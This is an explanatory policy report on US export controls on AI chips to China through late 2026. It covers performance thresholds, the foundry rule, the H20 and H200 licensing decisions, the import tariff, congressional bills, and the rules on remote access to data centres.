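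A company with many users would process their requests together, so that each reading of the weights served all of them. By the same calculation, the H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic capacity at about 37 simultaneous requests, while the H100 can handle nearly 300. The H100 is therefore much better for heavy traffic with short questions. The gap narrows for long conversations, because each one adds its own data for the chip to read, and users can't share that reading. It also narrows for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which became common about a year after the H20's release. The H20, which BIS had allowed because it was weak at training, became more valuable as developers shifted more of their computing to running models.

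### Memory and factory equipment

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory. The rule covers any stack whose speed divided by its area exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A typical HBM3-generation stack delivers about 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or more than 7 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. BIS said that every stack then in production was over the limit, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). This limit is much harder to design around than the one for processors, because a manufacturer would have to sell memory that is slower for its area than anything on the market.

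Most of these stacks come from South Korea. BIS brought them under US jurisdiction by adding them to the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. The control applies only to separate stacks, not to memory already mounted beside a processor, so it didn't stop exports of the H20. It was aimed at companies such as Huawei, which can have processors made in China but relied on foreign memory. According to the Congressional Research Service, Beijing has reportedly pressed Washington to relax the memory controls, which suggests that they are hurting China.

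China could also try to make the memory itself, so the December rule added controls on the equipment for doing that. The regulations describe each type of machine by what it can do. For example, one entry covers etching machines that can cut features less than 100 nanometres wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. Another covers lithography machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or smaller, with resolution worked out from a formula:

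Resolution = 0.25 × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. Many machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. If there is air between the lens and the wafer, the aperture is at most about 0.93 and the resolution is 52 nanometres, so the machine is outside the entry. Replacing the air with water raises the aperture to 1.35 and improves the resolution to 36 nanometres. The entry also requires the machine to line up each layer of the pattern with the next to within 1.5 to 2.4 nanometres. More accurate machines fall under a separate entry.

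Definitions like these can miss chips they are meant to cover. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted supplies to factories making memory at "18 nanometres" or below, a label that doesn't correspond to any single measurement. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Chinese memory maker ChangXin reportedly recalculated its chips' features so that they fell outside the controls. In December 2024 BIS replaced the label with physical measurements from an industry roadmap, including a density of more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. Six weeks later it lowered the figure to 0.20, explaining that the roadmap described a theoretical model and that the memory factories actually produced at this level was less dense.

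### The foundry rule

All these tests depend on knowing what a chip can do. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may not know this. A customer can lie about its chip's speed, and the contract may forbid the foundry from analysing the design file. Even with the file, performance can be hard to judge. The customer can also order a modest-looking die and have a packaging company combine it with others into a controlled product.

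BIS had warned foundries in 2023 to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance thresholds. In January 2025 it therefore reversed the burden of proof. Foundries and packaging companies must now presume that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with three-dimensional transistors, is an upper-tier AI chip for data centres. On its face this includes the processor in any recent smartphone. The January 2025 rule gave them three ways to overcome the presumption:

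- BIS trusts the designer. It named 33 approved companies at the outset, including Nvidia, Apple, Boeing and the payments company Block. Other designers with headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries can count as "authorised" if they give the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which the foundry passes on to BIS.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other D:5 countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
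- One of 24 approved packaging companies does the packaging and confirms the same thing.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The foundry estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the area of the die by the number its process can fit into a square millimetre. If a process can fit 100 million, any product with 300 square millimetres or more of such silicon reaches the 30 billion limit, whatever the circuits do. The method is crude, but it needs only facts the foundry already has or can get from the packaging company.

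Authorised status was meant to be temporary. Designers had until 13 April 2026 to apply for full approval, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) extended the deadline to 31 December 2026. Designers that apply by then can keep the status for up to 180 days.

The November 2026 rule kept the presumption but removed two ways of overcoming it for many designers. Foundries can no longer rely on a transistor count, whether their own or an approved packaging company's, if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia or another country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. The same applies to Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries that BIS added to the licence requirement, according to the Korean trade journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. These designers can now overcome the presumption only by being approved or authorised.

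The purpose of the change, as 이 describes it, is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in South-East Asia that order AI chips in pieces, each below the transistor limit. The change will also affect legitimate businesses. Small designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor counts, and a start-up in Singapore will now have to apply to Washington before a Korean or Taiwanese foundry can treat its chip as harmless. Chinese designers are worse off because BIS doesn't accept companies with headquarters in China as approved or authorised designers. If a Chinese company has phone processors made in Taiwan with an advanced process, the foundry must treat them as AI chips, however small they are.

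### Is a fixed threshold a good idea?

The obvious weakness of a published limit is that designers can build chips to fall just below it. The H20 was one of three chips that Nvidia announced for China in November 2023, and each was just under a different limit. The L20 has a TPP of about 1,912 and a density of 3.14, against a density limit of 3.2. The smaller L2 is much denser but has a TPP of 1,544, against a TPP limit of 1,600. These designs were legal, and they were predictable because Nvidia had a large Chinese business to protect.

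A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as chips improve. The original threshold, a TPP of 4,800, matched the best data-centre chip of 2020. By 2025 Nvidia was selling a gaming chip, the RTX 5090, with a TPP of about 6,700, so a threshold meant for specialised AI hardware now covers an expensive consumer product. If BIS doesn't change it, it will cover more and more ordinary goods. The fixed threshold also widens the gap between the chips China can buy freely and the best available. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but less than 7 per cent of the B200's. A wider gap suits officials who want the largest possible lead, but not those who want China to depend on American chips.

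The argument for keeping a fixed threshold is legal certainty. Engineers start designing a chip years before anyone sells it, and a foundry has to know whether it needs a licence before it ships an order. Under a standard such as "useful for training advanced AI", companies would have to guess how officials would interpret it, and cautious ones would refuse lawful business. Companies complained about uncertainty in 2022, when one told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that its first rule was so complex that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or "over-comply". BIS denied that only a handful of experts could follow the rule, but it simplified the calculations. It also described the foundry rule as a response to companies that wanted clearer instructions on how to check a chip.

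BIS now also uses TPP to decide when a data centre serving Chinese customers needs a licence, with a limit of 12 million for the combined computing power it supplies, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

BIS can also require a licence for a particular product without changing the published thresholds, by informing the company directly. The US government did this to Nvidia with the H20 in April 2025. That closed the gap faster than a new rule would have, but it left Nvidia holding chips it had designed to be legal. If BIS did this often, companies would stop trusting the published thresholds and lose most of the certainty they provide. Scheduled threshold increases, like those in the foundry rule, are a less disruptive way to account for technical progress, but they don't stop designers from building to the limit.

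On balance, the fixed threshold has worked better than its reputation suggests. Under the 2023 revision, the best data-centre chip that Nvidia could freely sell to China went from the H800 to the H20, which cut arithmetic speed by 85 per cent. But memory speed rose by about a fifth and link speed more than doubled, because the new test measured neither. The problem seems to lie more in what BIS chose to measure than in using fixed thresholds. BIS probably should have limited memory speed as well in 2023, although Nvidia would then have looked for something else the rule left out.

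## Which AI chips may be sold to China, and how has that changed since 2025?

As of December 2026, US companies can apply to sell Nvidia's H200, AMD's similar MI325X and weaker AI chips to China, and BIS decides case by case. It normally refuses applications for faster chips, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, which is much weaker than the H200, then allowed them again within months. Chinese companies have received far fewer H200s than BIS has approved, mainly because Beijing has held back imports. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November 2026.

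### The H20 reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. It cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, where their fast links would be useful. Five days later officials said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. AMD faced the same requirement for its MI308.

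In mid-July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences after all, although the H20 had not changed since April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China. He also called the H20 only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and argued that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Including the chip in a trade deal was the bigger change in policy. If Washington will trade a security control for magnets, Beijing has an incentive to withhold something else the next time it wants a control lifted.

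In August, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. He said he had asked for 20 per cent and that Huang had bargained him down. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it.

There was very little revenue to share. On 31 July Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, which the company denied existed, and they later discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, and 15 per cent of that is about $7.5 million.

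### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent going to the US government. The offer excluded Blackwell chips and their successors. The H200 has nearly seven times the arithmetic speed of the H20, so this was a much larger concession than the one in July. The announcement followed a summit with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

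The government justified the sales by saying they would strengthen national security. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the agency, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is the argument for keeping China dependent on American chips.

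In the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the conditions on sales were meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities did not exceed those of the United States. This is a more modest aim than in 2022, when the Biden administration wanted as large a lead as possible. The newer aim leaves room to sell China a great deal.

### What the January 2026 rule requires

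The rule took effect on 15 January 2026. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The figures below come from the manufacturers' specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
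| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS seems to have set the TPP limit just above the MI325X's TPP. It also added a limit on memory bandwidth, which its 2023 test did not measure, but the H200 falls well below that limit.

The rule covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so Nvidia can't design a new one to fit the speed limits. Those limits alone would not exclude a cut-down Blackwell chip, which Trump said in August 2025 he might allow. A B200 with one die instead of two would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a memory speed of 4,000 gigabytes a second.

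The exporter must also meet a series of conditions, most of them by certifying facts to BIS:

- **US supply.** Sales to China must not delay any US customer's order for advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users.
- **Volume.** China's total must not exceed 50 per cent of what US customers have received of the same product since it went on sale. The rule measures both amounts in TPP, but for a single product this comes to the same thing as counting chips.
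- **Users.** The chips must not go to military, military-intelligence or weapons users, or to anyone on the Entity List. Those users must not have remote access to them either.
- **Customer screening.** The buyer must have procedures for checking who its own customers are. The exporter describes these to BIS, along with the physical security of the site.
- **Remote users.** The exporter must list any intended cloud customers located in, or belonging to companies based in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.
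- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check every shipment there before it leaves. It can test a sample from each batch.

Meeting all of these earns the exporter a case-by-case review, which can still end in refusal.

The supply condition is very hard to meet if BIS reads it literally. TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips on closely related production processes, so whenever production is at full capacity, an H200 for China uses capacity that could have gone to a better chip for an American customer. The volume cap is easier to check. If Nvidia has delivered a million H200s in the United States, it can send 500,000 to China. The cap will more or less stop growing as American customers move to newer chips.

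Laboratory testing can detect a chip that is faster than declared, but it cannot show who will use the chip in China. BIS relies on what the Chinese buyer tells the exporter for that information. Under the rule, BIS will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications, but the rule does not specify how.

Under one less-noticed condition, a buyer that rents out computing power must agree not to transfer model weights trained on the chips to any user the licence application didn't disclose, unless BIS authorises it. Alibaba sells cloud computing and publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would stop it from publishing a model trained on licensed H200s, although BIS would struggle to prove which chips had trained the model.

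The rule also treats a Chinese company differently depending on where it wants the chips. If Tencent orders H200s for a data centre in China, BIS reviews the application case by case, but if the data centre is in Malaysia, BIS presumes denial.

### How the government collects its share

Nvidia has to bring H200 chips into the United States before sending them to China, rather than shipping them directly from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them. This is because the January rule loosened the review policy only for exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes that it will deny licences for chips shipped to China from anywhere else. When the chips enter the United States, customs charges a 25 per cent import tariff. They then go through the testing laboratory before leaving for China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) says the purpose of the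 detour is to collect the tariff.

This arrangement replaced the 15 per cent revenue share, which was legally questionable. ECRA forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with a licence application. The administration would struggle to defend the payments as voluntary, even though Nvidia and AMD agreed to them, because the companies had to pay to get their licences. Critics also cited the Constitution, which says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". That objection was less certain, because H20s shipped from Taiwan to China do not leave from an American state.

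The tariff avoids the ban on licence fees, at least in form, and the Constitution allows taxes on imports. Trump imposed it under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. But the H200s bound for China now leave from an American state, which strengthens the constitutional objection. The tariff also exempts most chips that stay in the country, including those for US data centres, so it falls mainly on chips passing through. A judge could reasonably call it an export tax, which the Constitution forbids. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo, as this tariff does.

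The courts may never rule on the question. Nvidia and AMD pay the tariff and have the clearest right to sue, but they could lose the licences if they won.

The payments also create an awkward incentive, because the government now earns money each time officials approve a sale, and those officials are supposed to judge only the security risk. A 25 per cent tariff doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese military, and there is little reason to require a licence for a chip that wouldn't help the military.

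### Many approvals, few deliveries

By May 2026 the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy H200s. The quantities became public only on 19 November, when Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to release licensing records.

By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips across 21 applications, according to *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). The total included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. BIS approved about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips the companies had requested. Measured by TPP, 879,868 H200s equal roughly 390,000 Blackwell chips, more than twice the highest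 estimate Feith gave the Senate for Huawei's entire 2026 production.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) stresses that Alibaba and Tencent are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved chip sales to them. The list mainly limits a company's business with the Pentagon and doesn't block exports to the company. BIS applies its own definition of a military user, so it could approve these sales without breaking its rule. The approvals are harder to reconcile with the military-civil fusion argument for the controls.

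Accounts differ on how carefully BIS examined the applications, though they could both be true. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Nvidia said that the process had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

Deliveries were much smaller. In July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia said H200 sales to China were less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in its second quarter, which ended that month. Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, or 9 per cent of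 the number approved.

The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which withheld approval for large-scale imports even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. Beijing wants to reduce its dependence on US technology, and it had good reason to be wary after Washington cut off the H20 without notice. AsiaOne reports that several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each. This looks like rationing, with the leading developers getting some good chips and everyone else remaining a potential customer for Huawei.

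The same report estimates that around 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because if all of them had been part of the $2.4 billion in sales, they would have sold for $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either most of them were still unsold or the estimate is too high. If it is even roughly right, these chips matter more than any future shipments. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips have already completed the export that BIS controls most directly, and Beijing could let them in at any time.

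### The position after November 2026

On 17 November, Nvidia told investors that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had left them out of its forecast. It gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. The January rule remains in force, so Nvidia stopped the sales itself and could apply to resume them.

The administration doesn't seem to want a tighter rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", days after BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad.

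The Shenzhen meeting between Trump and Xi on 19 November left the chip dispute unresolved. The Chinese account promised an action plan for stable relations and more cooperation on AI, according to *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (China Money Network, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December and that their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Chips could easily become part of the next bargain, as they did in July 2025.

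### Should Congress have a say?

BIS moved H200 export licence applications for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review without a vote in Congress, and members of both parties have tried to limit the agency's power to make such changes.

The GAIN AI Act, from the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to US buyers before selling them to China or other countries under an arms embargo. Its supporters argued that American start-ups and universities shouldn't have to wait behind Chinese companies for chips. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve others and that the bill would restrict competition. The Senate included the measure in its annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final version that December. The supply condition in the January rule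 is similar, but BIS can repeal it and American buyers have no right to enforce it. Both measures would let any number of chips go to China once American demand was met, so neither is really a security test.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would go further. Mast's version, which his committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to China much as it reviews arms sales. BIS would have to notify Congress before licensing a sale, and Congress would have 30 days to block it by joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. The notification might achieve more than the power to block. If the rule had been in force, lawmakers would have learned about the H200 licences before BIS granted them, and the public wouldn't have had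 to wait until November to find out.

Banks put a version of the act into the Senate's defence bill in July 2026 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the act, a chip-tracking bill and another export-control measure to the final bill. The act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Negotiators included all three measures in the text they released on 8 December (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). Both chambers still had to vote on the bill and, according to press reports, were expected to pass it within days.

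Opponents say the defence bill is the wrong place for chip policy. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, called for a bill without such additions to avoid harming the chip industry (Tiahrt, 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A more practical objection is that a statute is slow to change, so under a ban the president couldn't offer Blackwell chips to China in return for something the United States needs more.

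Supporters would say that is the purpose of the ban. BIS already presumes it will deny licences for Blackwell chips, so the ban would have little immediate effect on trade, but the administration could no longer reverse its policy as it did with the H20 and H200. An 18-month ban passed in December 2026 would last until about June 2028, when Blackwell chips will be roughly four years old. H200 sales would remain legal, subject to BIS approval.

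## Can Chinese companies rent the chips they may not buy?

Chinese companies can still rent American AI chips in other countries, but large rentals have needed a US licence since 19 November 2026. Before that, they could generally rent as many as foreign data centres would supply, including Blackwell chips that BIS wouldn't let them buy. Buying chips through an overseas subsidiary has required a BIS licence since November 2023.

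### Why the shipping rules missed remote use

A company in Shanghai that rents servers in Malaysia receives the results of the chips' computations, but not the chips or the technology to make them. BIS said in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that this kind of rental fell outside the EAR, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Similarly, BIS did not count it as an export when a foreign customer used a program on an American server, as long as the customer couldn't download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

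This gap became serious once BIS began restricting AI chips, because renting a chip is nearly as good as owning one. The customer wants the trained model, which is a file, and even a model with a trillion weights fits on a portable drive.

Two Chinese companies have rented AI chips in South-East Asia without needing a US licence. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that one had rented about 300 servers in a Malaysian data centre to train its models. Four of its engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives, which held nearly five petabytes of training data. Later that year the newspaper reported that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought 32 racks containing about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a Shanghai AI company to use.

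South-East Asia suited this business because it is close to China and, in practice, exporters needed no licence to send AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore or Thailand. One supplier was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of smuggling. It served Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

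### Buying through an overseas subsidiary

The October 2022 controls depended on where a chip was going. A Chinese internet company couldn't import an A100, but its Singapore subsidiary could buy one and install it in Singapore for the parent company's engineers to use remotely.

BIS ended this in November 2023 with a headquarters test that applies to both the buyer and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain. A Dublin company whose ultimate parent is in Hangzhou counts as Chinese, even if it is owned through a Singapore holding company.

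The test covers only the company that receives the chips. If the Dublin company couldn't get a licence, it could rent the same model of chip from an Irish-owned data centre.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried a broader approach in its last week. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country.

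| Tier | Countries | Treatment of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Poland, Singapore and Malaysia | A quota for each country, with extra allowances for approved data centres |
| 3 | D:5 countries, including China, and Macau | Normally refused |

Each tier 2 country had a quota of 790 million TPP. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts this at roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 TPP each, which is what an H100 scores. A country could double its quota by giving the US government certain assurances.

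A separate exception for smaller orders let a customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a notice to exporters, describes this as well below what training the most advanced models requires. King & Spalding explain that another exception covered developing, producing and storing chips.

The quotas would have limited rentals indirectly, because a Malaysian operator can't rent out chips it doesn't have. They would also have made it less useful to move the trade to another country, since most alternatives had quotas too. This was the best argument for a worldwide system, because if Washington restricts only the countries where it has already found a problem, buyers can move to another country.

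Chipmakers and many friendly governments opposed the rule. The rule put ten members of the European Union in tier 1 and the other seventeen, including Poland, in tier 2, although goods move freely within the EU's single market. Nvidia and other companies objected to quotas on countries that had done nothing wrong, and warned that buyers there would turn to Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, saying that it burdened companies and damaged relations with tier 2 countries.

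That announcement accidentally cast doubt on the headquarters test. The Diffusion Rule had moved the test for the most powerful chips to a different section of the regulations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains. The test for less powerful chips stayed in the original section. If BIS was ignoring everything the Diffusion Rule had added, an exporter could argue that a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary needed a licence for a weaker chip but not for a Blackwell. BIS can't have intended this, but companies had to work out which parts of an unenforced rule still applied.

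The uncertainty lasted for about a year. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that exporters still needed a licence to supply companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, wherever the chips were going. BIS presented this as an existing requirement, so a company that had acted as if no licence was needed couldn't assume its earlier sales were lawful.

BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, including the tiers, the quotas and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the exception for companies that develop and manufacture chips.

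### Renting from an independent operator

The November 2026 rule controls AI chips according to how a data centre will use them, without declaring remote access to be an export. A company needs a licence to send AI chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another D:5 country.

In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoids finding out. A server maker that sells to a Malaysian operator therefore can't protect itself by not asking who the operator's customers are. But if the operator has no Chinese customers and no apparent plans to serve any, the seller doesn't need a licence under this part of the rule.

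The operator may also need a licence later, because a change of use counts as an in-country transfer. For example, an operator that buys chips to serve local banks needs a licence if it later rents enough of them to a Chinese AI company to exceed the limit. This applies even if the operator bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter.

Companies also can't avoid the rule by building American chips into foreign servers. The usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of US content doesn't apply if a company knows the chips are going to a data centre the rule covers.

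Operators that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says they will "face future export restrictions". BIS is threatening to cut off their future supply, rather than simply to fine them. It may have preferred this because an operator that signed its contracts under the 2009 opinion can reasonably argue that it broke no law. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements "contestable". The threat could work anyway, since a data centre business that can't buy Nvidia's next chips will soon lose customers.

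Under the rule, BIS reviews applications for large rentals case by case, whereas it normally refuses to let a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary buy the chips. Treating rentals more leniently has some logic, because rented chips stay outside China and an operator can cut off a customer that breaks the terms. The operator may also be able to see how many chips a customer is using and for how long. But the operator can't undo a training run, and a customer that has downloaded the weights can use the model without the operator's permission.

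The exemption for commercial recommender systems could matter a great deal to ByteDance, which owns TikTok. It also makes the rule harder to enforce, because the same chips can run a recommender system or train a language model. An operator can ask customers what they are doing and look for suspicious patterns of use, but it usually can't read their data or code. Some recommender systems use the same kind of neural network as language models, which makes their patterns of use harder to tell apart.

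### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

An H200 has a TPP of 15,824, so a data centre can supply 758 of them to Chinese customers without exceeding the limit. The figures below use Nvidia's published speeds without sparsity. TPP uses the bit length that gives the highest score, which is 4 bits for the newer racks. Each rack holds 72 chips.

| Equipment | TPP per chip or rack | Number that reaches 12 million |
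|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,824 | 758 chips, or about 95 eight-chip servers |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 chips, or about 42 eight-chip servers |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 2.88 million | 4.2 racks |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 4.32 million | 2.8 racks |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | about 10.1 million | 1.2 racks |

The Vera Rubin is Nvidia's newest rack. Roach (2026), in *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*, described one already running OpenAI's software in July. The table uses the rack's training speed, but Nvidia also advertises a higher speed for running models, which depends on compressing data as the chip works. If BIS counted that figure, a single rack would score 14.4 million and exceed the limit.

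The known rentals are far above the limit. The 32 racks in Indonesia come to about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the limit. The limit is also less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer in a tier 2 country buy each year without using any of the national quota.

But 758 H200s are still enough to train a useful model. DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million hours of chip time on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as the H200. The same training would take about five months on 758 H200s. A leading developer in late 2026 uses vastly more, so the limit would keep Chinese companies from training the largest models at a single unlicensed site, but not smaller ones.

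The limit will also affect more customers as hardware improves. In 2024 a Chinese company needed a room full of servers to reach 12 million TPP, but it will soon need only one or two racks. Unless BIS raises the limit, operators will have to seek licences for fairly ordinary business customers.

### Licences for five more countries

The second part of the rule requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for transfers within those countries, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

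According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies with US headquarters do not need one of these licences as long as the exporter files monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Either company falls under the remote-access control if it wants to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. The exemption probably reduces risk, since Washington can investigate and punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which the five governments are unlikely to welcome.

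Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS published no country-by-country evidence of the diversion risk behind its choice of countries, and did not show that new licences would achieve more than better enforcement of the old rules. There is public evidence of large chip rentals to Chinese companies in Malaysia and Indonesia, but the case for including Brazil is harder to judge.

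BIS also threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing against governments that tolerate evasion. This gives those governments a reason to police the data centres in their countries, which BIS can't easily do from Washington.

### Will the rule work?

An operator can comply only if it knows who ultimately owns its customers. That is easy with Alibaba but much harder with a new company that has local directors and a parent in an offshore tax haven. The Chinese company in the Wall Street Journal's Malaysian case first rented chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. When scrutiny there increased, it registered a company in Malaysia with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent.

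A careful operator could ask for ownership records, check where payments come from and refuse customers who won't answer, but it would still have trouble with resellers, which rent computing power in bulk and sell it to customers the operator never meets. The rule covers indirect access, so the operator can't ignore these sales. Companies can also change their nationality under the test. In 2025 the Chinese AI start-up Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore. If a company moves its senior staff and parent company but leaves many of its engineers in China, an operator may be unable to give BIS a clear answer about the company's nationality.

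Splitting an order may be an easier way round the rule. The limit applies to one data centre, or to several "linked data centres" that share resources, balance work and copy data between them as a unified whole. Without the provision on linked centres, an operator could divide one large facility into several small ones on paper. The provision also reflects how companies now build the biggest systems. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that limits on power and cooling are pushing the largest clusters beyond a single data centre.

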